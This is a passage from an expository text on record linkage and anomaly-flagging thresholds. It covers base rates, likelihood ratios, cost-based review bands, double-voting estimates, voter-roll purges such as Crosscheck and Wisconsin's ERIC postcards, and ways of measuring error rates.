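Some pairs of records are hard to link correctly because the two people are related. Twins share a birth date, often a surname, and sometimes an address. With the illustrative m and u values from the four-field example above, twins who match on surname, birth date and postcode but have different first names get a multiplied ratio of about 120 million in favour of being one person. That is higher than the 68 million in that example for two records of the same person, who had moved house.

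The mixture formula shows where the multiplication goes wrong. If 10,000 people in a file of a million live in the same postcode as a twin with the same surname, they form 5,000 of the file's roughly 500 billion pairs, so r is only one in 100 million. Almost all of these twin pairs have the vector in question, so u(unusual) is close to 1. Unrelated people produce the same vector by coincidence in only about 250 pairs. Twins therefore account for 95% of the false matches with this vector, and the true likelihood ratio is about 5.6 million, a twentieth of the ratio that multiplication gives. Because the file mixes twins with strangers, the fields can be strongly dependent across the whole file even if they are independent among strangers.

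Birth date usually distinguishes a parent and child with the same name, but clerks sometimes record it wrong. In most states, Goel and colleagues found almost no pairs of voters registered at one address with the same first name, last name and birth date, but they found a significant number in seven states, including Mississippi. Many of these pairs had different suffixes, such as "Jr." and "Sr.", which suggests that somebody had recorded the same birth date for father and son. An error in one field was thus much more likely when the other fields already agreed, which violates independence.

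First names and surnames can be statistically dependent even among unrelated people. Resnick points out that two different people who share a first name are more likely than others to share a last name, because both vary with ethnicity. Suppose a community makes up a tenth of the population, one in 50 of its members has a certain first name, one in 50 has a certain surname, and nobody outside it has either. Each name then belongs to one person in 500 overall, and multiplying those rates gives one person in 250,000 with both. If the names are independent within the community, the real figure is one in 25,000. A rule that multiplies the overall rates would overstate the evidence against everyone with that full name by a factor of ten, and all of them would be members of that community.

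Resnick proposes correcting the odds with an extra factor for every two fields that both agree, and estimating these factors by fitting the predicted number of pairs with each vector to the actual number. This can fix the average but can't pick out the twins, because all pairs with a given vector still get the same ratio.

### Counting double votes

First names also depend on birth dates, which greatly affected estimates of double voting. Michael McDonald and Justin Levitt published the first extensive study in 2008. In New Jersey's records of the 2004 presidential election, they found 884 pairs of votes with the same first name, last name and birth date. They estimated how many such pairs chance alone would produce by simulating the voters' birth dates, drawing each birth year from the age distribution of all voters and each birthday uniformly from the days of the year. Chance did not explain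 all of the pairs, and they estimated that between 300 and 500 people had voted twice. At the same rate, more than 10,000 people nationwide would have voted twice within the same state.

But people called June tend to have birthdays in June, and Josefinas were often born on 19 March, the name's feast day. More importantly, first names go in and out of fashion, so people who share one tend to be close in age. These patterns make coincidences more common than in the simulation.

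Goel and colleagues built these patterns into a model of the 2012 presidential election, using a commercial file that covered nearly every vote in the country. They made no attempt to identify individual double voters. The chance that any given matching pair was one person turned out to be below 5%, whereas studies that link voter files often demand between 75% and 95%. Instead they estimated a total. For every combination of first name, last name and birth year, let

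- n be the number of votes recorded under that name and birth year,
- d be the number of pairs among them that share a birthday, and
- s be the chance that two different people in the group share a birthday.

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If k of them are double votes, those k pairs always share a birthday, and each of the others does so with probability s. Solving for k gives

k = (d − s × n(n − 1)/2) / (1 − s)

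and adding up k over all names and years gives the national total.

Suppose 200 voters born in 1970 have the same full name, forming 19,900 pairs. If birthdays are uniform, s is 1/365 and coincidence should produce 54.5 matching pairs. If the file has 56, the estimate is about one and a half double votes. But if birthdays for that name cluster slightly, so that s is 1/355, coincidence explains all 56. Because small errors in s can change the estimate this much, the team estimated the distribution of birthdays separately for each first name. For rare names, which had little data, they relied mostly on the overall distribution.

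The analysis left out seven states with suspicious father-and-son pairs, along with votes whose recorded birthday was the first of the month, which officials sometimes enter when they don't know the real date. That left about 104 million votes, with 763,133 matching pairs. The model attributed 21,724 of these pairs (standard error 1,728) to double voting and the other 97% to different people. Scaled up to all 129 million votes, this is about 33,000 double votes, or one for every 4,000 voters. McDonald and Levitt's method, applied to the same 104 million votes, gives about 200,000 double votes. Most of the difference comes from changes over time in which first names are popular.

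Even one in 4,000 may be much too high, because it assumes that every recorded vote took place. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina state representative, was recorded as voting in both Carolinas in 2004 because his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book next to his old registration instead of her own. About 1.6 million voters in the sample had a second registration in another state. If clerks wrongly marked 1.3% of those registrations as having voted, they would create about 21,000 false double votes, nearly the whole estimate. The team compared poll books with electronic records in 47 Philadelphia precincts and found this error in 1% of unused registrations. At that rate, the national estimate would fall to about 10,000 double votes, or one in 13,000. Philadelphia's error rate may not match the national rate, however, and the audit could not detect mistakes in the poll books themselves,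 like the one in Jeter's case.

### The price of cancelling the earlier registration

Crosscheck advised states to cancel the older of two registrations when the last four Social Security digits also matched and the middle names were consistent. In 2017, Indiana passed a law that required counties to cancel a voter's registration, without contacting the voter first, if the same voter had later registered in another state.

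Iowa's Crosscheck list makes it possible to test this policy because it shows whether the Social Security digits matched. The 2012 list had 100,140 pairs of registrations. For about 65% of them, at least one state did not have the digits, so an official could not have compared them. Goel and colleagues looked up who had voted in the remaining 34,900 pairs.

| Who voted in 2012 | Same last four digits | Different last four digits |
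|---|---|---|
| Both registrations | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the earlier registration | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the later one, or date unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |

Of the 1,483 pairs in which both registrations were used to vote, seven, or about 0.5%, had the same digits. The birthday model had predicted 0.6% for these states without using the digits, so this result is good support for the method.

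Cancelling the earlier registration whenever the digits match would have stopped the seven double votes, but it would also have impeded 2,542 people who voted only once, using the registration that the rule treats as out of date. That is about 363 impeded votes for each double vote prevented, which the team rounds down to "more than 300". The number is large partly because some people move away and later return to their old registration, and partly because some states record the date when a voter first registered while others record the date of the last change.

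If officials ignored the Social Security digits and cancelled registrations on name and birth date alone, they would also impede the 1,678 voters in the second row who merely share a name and birth date with somebody, and one of the two people in each of the 1,476 pairs in the top row. The total would be about 5,700 impeded votes, or about 800 for each double vote.

Seven double votes is a small count, and chance alone could have halved or doubled it. In the 2014 election there were nine double votes and 2,018 legitimate votes on the earlier registration, or about 224 legitimate votes for each double vote. The states that share data may also be unusually good at deterring double voting. But even if double votes were ten times as common as in the Iowa data, the policy would impede about 36 legitimate votes for each one it stopped. Some of the affected voters may still be able to vote if they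 find out in time to register again.

Defenders of such policies can reply that their purpose is to clear out-of-date registrations, whether or not anyone misuses them. The rule is far better suited to that purpose. About 74% of the 34,900 pairs were one person registered twice, so its precision is about 74% for duplicate registrations, compared with seven in 34,900, or 0.02%, for double votes. The dispute is partly about whether the public hears the matches described as duplicate registrations or as double votes. In 2013 Crosscheck circulated a count of 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states, a phrase easily taken to mean people who voted twice.

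The courts blocked Indiana's law before anyone had to settle the calculations. Federal law lets a state remove a voter for having moved only if the voter confirms the move in writing, or fails to answer a notice and then does not vote in two federal general elections. According to Justia's *Common Cause Indiana v. Sullivan* (2021), the appeals court rejected the law and then a replacement that left the decision to county officials. The federal procedure works as a review band that delays the decision to allow for new evidence. The 2,542 people who voted on their earlier registration would have supplied that evidence by voting.

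### Meeting any k of n criteria

Some anomaly rules count how many suspicious criteria a person meets, rather than matching one record with another, and flag anyone who meets at least k out of n. For example, a police force might check which phones were near several unsolved crimes, or a bank might score accounts against a long list of warning signs.

People tend to overestimate such rules because they confuse the chance of a particular set of coincidences with the chance of any set of that size. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that checks 1,000 criteria and flags anyone who meets at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of meeting each criterion. The chance of meeting 15 criteria chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵, but there are about 7 × 10³² possible sets of 15. An innocent person meets five criteria on average, and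 the number met closely follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of meeting at least 15 is about 0.0226%. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226.

Counting criteria is also a kind of linkage rule. It adds up Fellegi and Sunter's weights after setting them all equal, which is optimal only if the criteria are equally informative and independent of one another. For example, a person who was near 15 burglaries because she delivers parcels gets the same score as one who was near 15 at three in the morning.

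In Pollanen's model, raising the threshold from 15 to 20 cuts the expected number of false alerts in the city from 226 to about 0.3. Pollanen's conclusion that beyond a certain scale no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure goes further than this result. How many real offenders the higher threshold would miss depends on how many criteria they meet, which the model leaves out because it assumes that everyone is innocent. Pollanen's argument is stronger when the amount of data grows and the threshold stays the same. If the number of criteria doubles to 2,000, the average innocent person meets ten, and a threshold of 15 flags about 83,000 people. A threshold of 20 still flags about 3,500.

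Pollanen also shows that unequal exposure concentrates false alerts. In one example, two neighbourhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents, and a system flags anyone who meets at least three of 100 criteria. The probability that a resident meets each criterion is 0.5% in the lightly watched neighbourhood and 2% in the heavily watched one. The expected numbers of false alerts are about 1,400 and 32,300. A fourfold difference in exposure produces a 23-fold difference in false alerts because the threshold is far above the average number of criteria met in the first neighbourhood but close to the average in the second. In an illustration with US census data, a subgroup of 2% accounted for 17% of the false alerts at a high threshold, while the least exposed group accounted for none.

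Pollanen argues that thresholds cannot remove this disparity either, because setting a different one for each group only builds the unequal surveillance into the rule. But a threshold of six in the heavily watched neighbourhood would reduce its false alerts to about 1,700. The likelihood ratio also supports a higher threshold there, since meeting three criteria is weak evidence where the average resident meets two. Pollanen's objection is stronger as a point about fairness and missed offenders, because offenders in the heavily watched neighbourhood would have to meet twice as many criteria before anyone noticed them.

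The model's most important assumption is probably that the criteria are independent. Someone who works on a street with many burglaries will be near several of them for the same reason, so high counts are more common than the Poisson formula predicts. A rough calculation in the paper suggests that 10,000 location cells across a city could carry only as much information as 64 independent ones. Dependence between people matters less than Pollanen suggests, because the expected number of false alerts remains 226 as long as each person's chance of causing one stays the same. However, a festival or a football match may cause many of the alerts to arrive together. Pollanen has not tested the predictions on a working surveillance system, and data from such systems are usually secret.

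## Where should the threshold lie when illegitimate cases are rare?

In Pollanen's imaginary city, raising the threshold from 15 criteria to 20 removed nearly all the false alerts. Whether 20 is a good threshold depends on how many offenders the city has and how bad each kind of error is, neither of which is in the model. The number of offenders also affects how far an alert can be trusted.

Suppose a rule examines N cases with a base rate of π. It flags the πN illegitimate cases, except for the share that it misses. It also flags some of the (1 − π)N legitimate cases, in proportion to its false alarm rate. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives precision, and N cancels out:

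precision = π × (1 − miss rate) / [π × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − π) × false alarm rate]

If a file of one million records contains 100 illegitimate ones, a rule that catches 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 0.5% correctly flags 95 records. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,900, which is about 5,000. Precision is therefore 95 out of about 5,095, or 1.9%.

Raising the catch rate would hardly help, since precision would stay below 2% even if the rule caught all 100 illegitimate records. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500, roughly a fiftieth of its present level. Of the records that the rule passes, 99.9995% are legitimate, mostly because 99.99% of the whole file is legitimate.

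The base rate is often a guess, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. With the rule above, precision is 16% if one record in 1,000 is illegitimate and 0.2% if one in 100,000 is. The same paper suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are more common. If officials knew of 10,000 records that contained 80 of the 100 bad ones, the rule would flag 76 of those 80 and about 50 legitimate records, for a precision of 60%, but nobody would look for the other 20 bad records.

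### The base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to software that watches computers for intruders. The fallacy is to judge a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 legitimate events, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real.

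Lowering the detection rate to a more realistic 70% matters much less. At the stricter false alarm rate, it reduces the share of alarms that are real from 67% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than misses, limit what a detector can do, and then compared published test results with the target false alarm rate of one in 100,000. The anomaly-based detectors all had rates at least ten times too high, while the best of the other detectors came close to the target.

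Axelsson assumed the base rate rather than measuring it, and the rate depends on what counts as a case. His hypothetical site had about two dozen users. If the detector judged each user's whole day instead of each event, and the two intrusions came through different accounts, the base rate would be about 8%.

Later measurements suggest that the base-rate problem is real. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues of a working security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% were true attacks, or between two and 13 a day. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a business reason. The base rate also matters for AI agents. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of cases were attacks.

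### From evidence to odds

The precision formula is another form of the odds rule used earlier for pairs of records:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the file of a million records, the prior odds that a record is illegitimate are 1 to 9,999. The rule flags 95% of illegitimate records and 0.5% of legitimate ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.005, or 190. The posterior odds are 190 to 9,999, or about 1 to 53, which is the same 1.9% probability.

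The pair of records in the earlier example, with a ratio of 68 million, had about a 40% chance of being a match when two files of a million records each had 10,000 people in common. If the files have only 1,000 people in common, the prior odds are about one in a billion and the posterior odds are 0.068 to 1. The probability of a match falls to about 6%, so about 15 in 16 links made on evidence of this strength would be false. If the pair also agreed on another field with a ratio of 15, perhaps a middle initial, the odds of a match would be roughly even.

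The ratio of 190 is an average over everything the rule flags. Some flagged records are much more suspect than others, and those just above the threshold are the least suspect. The right threshold depends on whether those records are worth flagging.

### The threshold that costs least

Let p be the probability that a particular case is illegitimate, given all the evidence about it. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and passing it is a mistake with probability p. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

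- (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm, if the rule flags the case;
- p × cost of a miss, if the rule passes it.

Flagging is cheaper when p/(1 − p) is greater than the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Since p/(1 − p) is the posterior odds, it equals the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The rule should therefore flag a case when

likelihood ratio > (cost of false alarm / cost of miss) × (1 − π) / π

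Suppose a false alarm costs 100, a miss costs 5,000 and one case in 10,000 is illegitimate. The likelihood-ratio threshold is then (100 / 5,000) × 9,999, or about 200. If illegitimate cases were ten times rarer, it would be about 2,000.

At a ratio of 200, the probability that a case is illegitimate is only about 2%. Low precision does not prove that a threshold is wrong, because it can be worth troubling 50 people to stop one serious offence. The rule with a ratio of 190 falls just short of 200. Its 95 correct flags save 475,000, but its 5,000 false alarms cost about 500,000, so with these costs it would be slightly better not to run it.

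The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how much relative harm a policy assigns to each kind of error. In the Iowa data, cancelling the earlier of two registrations would have impeded about 363 legitimate votes for each double vote it stopped. As a way of preventing double votes, this policy makes sense only if you consider a double vote at least 363 times as harmful as an impeded legitimate vote.

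### When it pays to ask a person

Now suppose a person can review a case at a cost of 10 and always finds the right answer. Reviewing costs less than passing when 5,000p is more than 10, that is, when p is above 0.2%. It costs less than flagging without review when 100(1 − p) is more than 10, that is, when p is below 90%. In odds, these limits are 1 to 499 and 9 to 1. Multiplying both by 9,999 shows that review is the best choice for likelihood ratios between about 20 and about 90,000.

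In general, if a review costs r, the limits are:

lower limit = r / (cost of miss − r) × (1 − π) / π

upper limit = (cost of false alarm − r) / r × (1 − π) / π

The single threshold of 200 lies inside the review band. A case with a ratio of 200 has an expected cost of about 98 whether the rule flags it or passes it, so a perfect review is worthwhile if it costs less than 98. If a review costs more than that, no case is worth reviewing and the band disappears.

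Under the upper limit, a flag can go unreviewed only if its chance of being wrong is no more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of a false alarm, here 10%. Sadinle's loss function for linking files is similar but distinguishes two kinds of false match. If a record has no partner in the other file, linking it to any record is one mistake. If it does have a partner, linking it to the wrong record also leaves the right one unlinked, so Sadinle makes the loss at least as large as those of a false match and a missed match combined. If the loss is larger than that sum, a link requires a higher probability when another record is also a plausible match. *Multifile Partitioning for Record Linkage and Duplicate Detection* (2021) uses a similar scheme, with an option to abstain.

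### Reviewers who make mistakes or run out of time

Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly clear 10% of the illegitimate cases they see and wrongly confirm 5% of the legitimate ones. The expected cost of a review is no longer 10 but

10 + 0.10 × 5,000p + 0.05 × 100(1 − p)

With this cost, the band shrinks to between about 33 and 1,700. The upper limit falls so far because a fallible reviewer may miss a strong case sent for review, at a cost of 5,000.

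At a ratio of 1,700, a case has only about a 14% chance of being illegitimate, so the rule would act without review against people who are probably innocent. Anyone who finds that unacceptable presumably gives a false alarm a weight above 100. With a weight of 1,000, the band for the same reviewers runs from about 130 to about 18,000.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers make mistakes at the same rate whatever cases they see. Near the bottom of the original band, 499 cases in 500 are legitimate. Axelsson infers from research on power stations, paper mills and large ships that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before false alarms become that common, probably by the time half are false. Nobody had yet done such experiments in computer security. If reviewers become careless, a wide band raises their miss rate, and its lower limit should be higher than the formula gives.

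Reviewers' time is also a constraint. If each alert took five minutes to review, 24,000 alerts would take 250 people a full day. Which cases a small team should review depends on what happens to the cases it doesn't review.

If the rule decides the cases that aren't reviewed, a review is most valuable at a ratio of 200, where flagging and passing cost the same, and becomes less valuable as the ratio moves away from 200 in either direction. The team should therefore review the cases with ratios around 200. This has the same effect as raising the price of a review until the team has time for every case in the band of ratios sent for review. At a price of 50, with perfect reviewers, the band would run from about 100 to about 10,000.

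Many organisations do not allow a rule to act without a person, so any case that nobody reviews passes. A review then saves 5,000p minus its own cost. This saving is greatest for the most suspect cases, so it makes sense for the team to start at the top of the list and work down. The threshold is wherever they have to stop. If they can check only 500 of the 5,095 flagged records, a random selection would contain about nine illegitimate ones. Checking the 500 with the highest ratios should find more, provided that the ratios help distinguish illegitimate records from legitimate ones.

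### Three ways to choose a threshold

Fellegi and Sunter's theorem and the cost rule both rank cases by likelihood ratio. They differ only in where they set the thresholds and in what information someone must supply to set them. Fellegi and Sunter also point out that any two thresholds on the ratio give the best rule for some pair of error levels, so the band from 20 to 90,000 is one of their rules too.

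| Method | Someone must choose | Someone must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed error levels | the error levels μ and λ | m and u |
| Lowest expected cost | the cost of each action for each kind of case | m, u and the base rate |
| Match probability against a tolerance | the largest acceptable chance of error | the match probability, which depends on the base rate |

Setting the threshold by fixed error levels requires the least knowledge. Fellegi and Sunter wrote a program that draws a sample of comparison vectors, mostly those with very high or very low weights, and sorts them by weight. For each vector, it prints the error rates μ and λ that would result from putting the threshold there. An analyst can then choose a threshold without estimating the base rate.

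The drawback is that the same threshold can imply very different priorities in different files. A threshold ratio of 200 is right if one case in 10,000 is illegitimate and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one case in 100,000 is illegitimate, keeping that threshold treats a miss as 500 times as bad, without anyone having to notice or defend the change.

In *Cost Optimal Record/Entity Matching*, Verykios, Elmagarmid and Moustakides (2001) repeat an objection they credit to Tepping, that Fellegi and Sunter's model ignores the unequal costs of the two errors, the cost of reviews and the mistakes reviewers make. This is a fair criticism of Fellegi and Sunter's theorem but less fair to their paper as a whole, where they suggest choosing μ and λ to minimise an expected loss that includes the cost of leaving pairs undecided.

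Tepping's 1968 model starts from costs. In its main example, a magazine publisher has to decide whether each subscription order came from an existing subscriber. The publisher's staff estimated the costs of five possible actions.

| Action | Cost if same person | Cost if different people | Cheapest when match probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | $0.00 | $6.01 | above 92% |
| Link for now and seek more information | $0.41 | $1.13 | 64% to 92% |
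| Do nothing until there is more information | $0.77 | $0.77 | never |
| Keep separate for now and seek more information | $0.82 | $0.41 | 19% to 64% |
| Keep separate | $2.59 | $0.00 | below 19% |

The review band now has two parts, which differ in how the publisher treats the order during the review. Officials who maintain a voter roll face the same choice when they decide whether a flagged voter stays registered during an investigation. With these costs, simply waiting is never the cheapest option.

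Tepping tried the model on about 192,000 pairs of records from a sample of orders, sorted into 52 classes by how closely the two records agreed. The publisher's existing rule, which its designers based on intuition, would have cost about $1,800 on this sample. Choosing the cheapest action for each class reduced that to about $950. The largest class had about 130,000 pairs and only about six matches. Treating every pair in it as two different people would have cost $15.54 in lost matches, while seeking more information about each pair would have cost more than $53,000. The estimated savings depend on the accuracy of the match judgments, which at least two people made for each pair. A planned closer investigation of a subsample never took place.

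Costs are the weak point of this method. Tepping thought that the cost of operations was often easy to estimate and that the cost of errors could depend largely on judgment, but that even rough guesses would be useful. The costs may also fall on different people. If an election office counts its own staff time but not the harm to a voter who loses a registration, the formula will set the threshold too low.

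Verykios and colleagues generalised Tepping's model to any number of actions and expressed its thresholds as likelihood ratios, each a ratio of cost differences multiplied by (1 − π)/π. They tested it on a million simulated comparisons, using the publisher's costs. When half of the pairs were matches, the total cost fell from about $223,000 with one field to under $2 with ten, so better evidence saved far more than adjusting a threshold could have. But the lowest base rate they tried was 10%, so their results are weak evidence about files in which matches are rare.

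Elections Canada updates its register of voters from other government files, and at first it matched the records with commercial software based on Fellegi and Sunter's theory. Block (2018), in *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model*, objects that the software's weight thresholds had no meaning outside the linkage process and that staff had to adjust them after looking at samples. Under the alternative rule, the agency accepts a pair if the chance that the records belong to different people is small enough to tolerate, and rejects it if the chance that they belong to the same person is small enough to tolerate. By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to setting thresholds on Fellegi and Sunter's likelihood ratio, provided that the probabilities are correct.

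The agency considers a false match worse than a missed one. A false match can corrupt a voter's entry or remove a legitimate voter from the list, and it is hard to undo, while later updates often correct a missed match. Block says that contacting voters about doubtful pairs is unrealistic because it would take time and burden the voters. Without a band of doubtful pairs set aside for review, the agency can keep only one of the two error rates within a set limit.

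To estimate the probability, Block compares how often birth dates agree with how often they would agree by chance. Consider all pairs that look alike in every other respect. Let r be the share of these that agree on birth date, p the share of true matches that agree and q the share of non-matches that agree. Then

probability of a match, given agreement = (p / r) × (r − q) / (p − q)

From a sample of 49,000 records, the agency estimated p at 98.77%. For a typical birth date, q is 0.01%. Suppose 100,000 pairs share a name but not an address. About ten of them should share a birth date by coincidence. If 20 pairs do, each has about a 50% chance of being a true match, and if 500 do, the chance is about 98%. The base rate comes from the file itself, much as in the birthday model of double voting.

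Block considers the model's assumptions quite realistic, but the assumption that different people share a birth date purely by chance looks doubtful, because people with the same first name tend to be close in age. If this doubled q to 0.02%, coincidence would explain all 20 pairs above, but the error would matter little for the 500.

A tolerance for false links can also mislead when the model is too confident. *A Flexible Model for Record Linkage* (2024) considers raising the probability required for a link from 0.5 to between 0.6 and 0.7, to keep the estimated share of false links below 10%. That estimate was too low, and the results were similar to those at 0.5. The effect of a tolerance also depends on whether it applies to each link or to the average. If 90 links are certain and ten each have a 50% chance of being false, the average chance is 5%, so a 10% tolerance on the average would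 keep all 100 links, while the same tolerance on each link would exclude the ten.

All three methods need m and u, which analysts often estimate from the files by assuming that the pairs form two groups, matches and non-matches. Sadinle warns that such a model will produce two groups even if the files have nobody in common, and cites Winkler's advice, based on experience at the Census Bureau, that matches should make up more than 5% of the pairs. If only one case in 10,000 is illegitimate, an analyst would need to estimate m and u from another source, such as a sample of cases whose status somebody has checked.

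### Strict thresholds and stale records

A threshold can control only the errors that the likelihood ratio measures. *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale* (Chaudhary, 2026) shows this with North Carolina's voter rolls. Chaudhary built a file of households from the 2016 register, covering 3.6 million voters in 60 counties. A matching program based on Fellegi and Sunter's model then took each remaining voter's name and address from eight years later, looked for that person's 2016 record and returned the household stored with it. Chaudhary could check every link because the state gives each voter a permanent number, which the program did not use.

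| Minimum match weight | Voters matched | Links to the right person | Household still exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 91.2% | 32.1% |
| 0 (even odds) | 88.4% | 97.8% | 35.0% |
| 10 | 67.0% | 99.5% | 39.8% |
| 20 | 50.6% | 99.8% | 42.6% |
| 25 | 27.4% | 99.8% | 42.4% |

The last two columns give shares of the voters matched. Raising the threshold helps prevent links to the wrong person, but with sharply diminishing returns. Raising the minimum weight from 0 to 10 loses about 12 correct links for every false one prevented. Raising it from 10 to 20 loses roughly 70 for every false one prevented, which is worthwhile only if a false link is at least 70 times as bad as a missing one.

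The stored household is usually wrong even when the link is right, because people have moved in or out, died, or reached voting age. A stricter threshold improves the last column mainly by excluding voters who have moved, since they no longer match on address. At a weight of 20 or more, 98.4% of the matched voters still live where they did in 2016. Their households are more likely to be unchanged, but only 42.2% of all voters who stayed put had exactly the same household after eight years, so a stricter threshold can't raise the share of correct households much above that. Even perfect links would change this share by only about a tenth of a percentage point for the voters matched at the default weight of 0, partly because many false links lead to someone else in the same household.

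Newer data made a much larger difference. When Chaudhary rebuilt the file every year, so that its records were about ten months old, the program still matched 96.5% of voters and returned exactly the right household for 80.0% of those it matched. The register still listed some people who had left, and one correction for this lowers the 80.0% to 69.3%. The program was also matching a register with a later version of itself, so its links are probably more accurate than links between unrelated files would be.

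A citizenship check can wrongly flag a voter in the same way if the immigration record dates from before the voter naturalised. A newer record would prevent that false alarm, but requiring a closer match would not.

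## How can the error rates be measured when the truth is unknown?

Most organisations that run an anomaly rule have nothing like the permanent voter numbers that let Chaudhary check every link. They investigate the flagged cases because they have to act on them, and they rarely learn the truth about the others.

Investigating the flagged cases is enough to calculate precision. In 2021 the technology firm Cyber Ninjas alleged problems with 34,278 registration records in Maricopa County, Arizona. County staff reviewed all of them and agreed that 37 had problems, a precision of 0.1%. These figures come from *The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations* (Richer, 2026). Richer oversaw the county's response and so was not a neutral judge. If illegitimate cases are rare, investigating the flagged cases also gives a good estimate of the false alarm rate, because almost all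 cases are legitimate and the total can stand in for the number of legitimate ones.

It does not give the miss rate, because the misses are among the cases that the rule passed. In the earlier file of a million records, the rule caught 95 of 100 illegitimate ones, and the other five are among the roughly 995,000 records it passed. If an official checks 10,000 of these at random, there is a 95% chance of finding none of the five. But finding none in 10,000 is also consistent with as many as 300 misses in the whole file, so the official could only say that the miss rate is between zero and 76%.

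Sampling more heavily just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling, makes better use of the official's time. This method still won't find many illegitimate records that look entirely ordinary, and in record linkage it can't find pairs that blocking excluded.

### People who never reply

Precision is also hard to measure when officials investigate flagged records only by sending a letter, because some people do not reply. In Denton County, 56 people did not reply, so precision could have been anywhere from 17% to 82%. Officials who count a missing reply as confirmation that the flag was correct get the highest possible figure, 82%.

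Wisconsin provided an unusual chance to measure how wrong it can be to assume that flagged voters have moved unless they say otherwise. In October 2017 the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a non-profit body that compares its member states' voter rolls with other records, gave the state the names of 341,855 voters who might have moved. The state sent them postcards. Only 6,153 people confirmed that they still lived at their registered address, and the state removed the other 335,702 from the roll. If everyone removed had moved, ERIC's flags had a precision of 98.2%.

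Some of the removed voters then came to vote in a primary election in February 2018. The state reactivated 12,133 registrations because of doubts about the data. For the next three elections, it also printed separate poll books of suspected movers, which voters could sign if they still lived at the old address. ERIC forbids its members to disclose whom it has flagged, but Wisconsin's poll books are public. *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (Huber, Meredith and colleagues, 2021) used poll books from a random sample of precincts to look up the 60,145 people listed. Of these, 1,695 had voted at the address that ERIC considered out of date, which implies about 9,000 people statewide, with a standard error of about 2,700. Roughly 730 more voted at the flagged address under a new registration number.

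| How the false alarm came to light | Voters |
|---|---|
| The voter returned the postcard | 6,153 |
| The state reactivated the registration | 12,133 |
| The voter voted at the flagged address | about 9,700 |

If the reactivations were justified, these false alarms make up about 8% of all the flags, and precision was at most 92%. True precision must be lower, because people who had neither moved nor voted aren't counted. Huber and colleagues estimate that at least about 4% of the flagged people in the poll books were wrongly flagged. The share was about 9% among those who voted somewhere in Wisconsin, which they think is probably too high for the whole group because someone who votes at the same address is easier to trace than someone who has moved. They call this share the "false mover error rate", but it is one minus precision, not a false alarm rate.

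The figures also show that failing to return the postcard is weak evidence of a move. About 78% of the roughly 28,000 voters in the table did not return it. Nearly all movers will also have failed to respond, since they could not truthfully confirm the old address. Someone who has moved is therefore at most about 1.3 times as likely not to respond as someone who hasn't, so a missing response barely changes the odds that a voter has moved. The post office returned 83,743 postcards as undeliverable, and those are better evidence. Huber and colleagues suggest that officials treat voters whose postcards were undeliverable differently from those who merely failed to answer.

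The errors were more common among minority voters. An estimated 2.7% of white voters in the poll books voted at the flagged address, compared with 6.5% of minority voters. The researchers used estimated probabilities of each voter's race. Differences in turnout do not explain the gap, because it persists among people who voted. About 10% of white voters in that group voted at the flagged address, compared with more than 21% of black voters and 17% of Hispanic voters. The gap between white and minority voters shrank by about a third when the researchers compared people within the same municipality.

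Voters who lived in blocks of flats or large households were slightly less likely to be false alarms. The researchers had expected both to account for much of the difference, since they make addresses easier to confuse. They now favour the explanation that minority voters move more often, which makes it harder to tell which of several addresses is the latest, but they had no histories of earlier moves to test this.

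Many of the false alarms had ordinary causes, such as a street name spelled differently in the motor vehicle records, or a car registered at a holiday home or a child's college address. Huber and colleagues do not want states to stop using ERIC, because a large majority of its flags were correct.

### Testing against a hidden identifier

Voting in Wisconsin revealed the truth only about those who voted. Researchers who link files often prefer to hide a reliable identifier from the linkage program, then use it to check the results, as Chaudhary did. Resnick and Asher review many studies that use such a "gold standard" in *Measurement of Type I and Type II Record Linkage Error*. Researchers can use it to find missed matches as well as false ones, provided that they also search for true pairs that the program rejected.

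The identifier usually exists for only some records, and those tend to be the better ones. In a study of tuberculosis records in England, for example, patients with and without a National Health Service number differed in age, sex and social circumstances. Resnick and Asher conclude that the very low error rates the study reported were probably biased. A study in Tanzania avoided this problem by establishing the true links by talking with the people concerned. When a computer then linked the same records, 39% of the links it made at the lowest threshold were false.

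A hand-checked sample works in the same way, with a person's judgment in place of the identifier. The reviewer needs information that the program did not have. Researchers can also count impossible links, such as a hospital admission after the patient's death, but this gives only a minimum number of false links, since a false link can be plausible.

The Census Bureau tested its record matching by hiding Social Security numbers. Its Person Identification Validation System replaces the personal details on a record with an anonymous key, so that analysts can follow one person through many files without seeing a name. If a record has a Social Security number, the system looks it up and checks that the name and birth date agree. Otherwise the record goes through a series of search modules. These add up Fellegi and Sunter's weights for name, birth date and other fields, and assign a key if the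 total passes a threshold.

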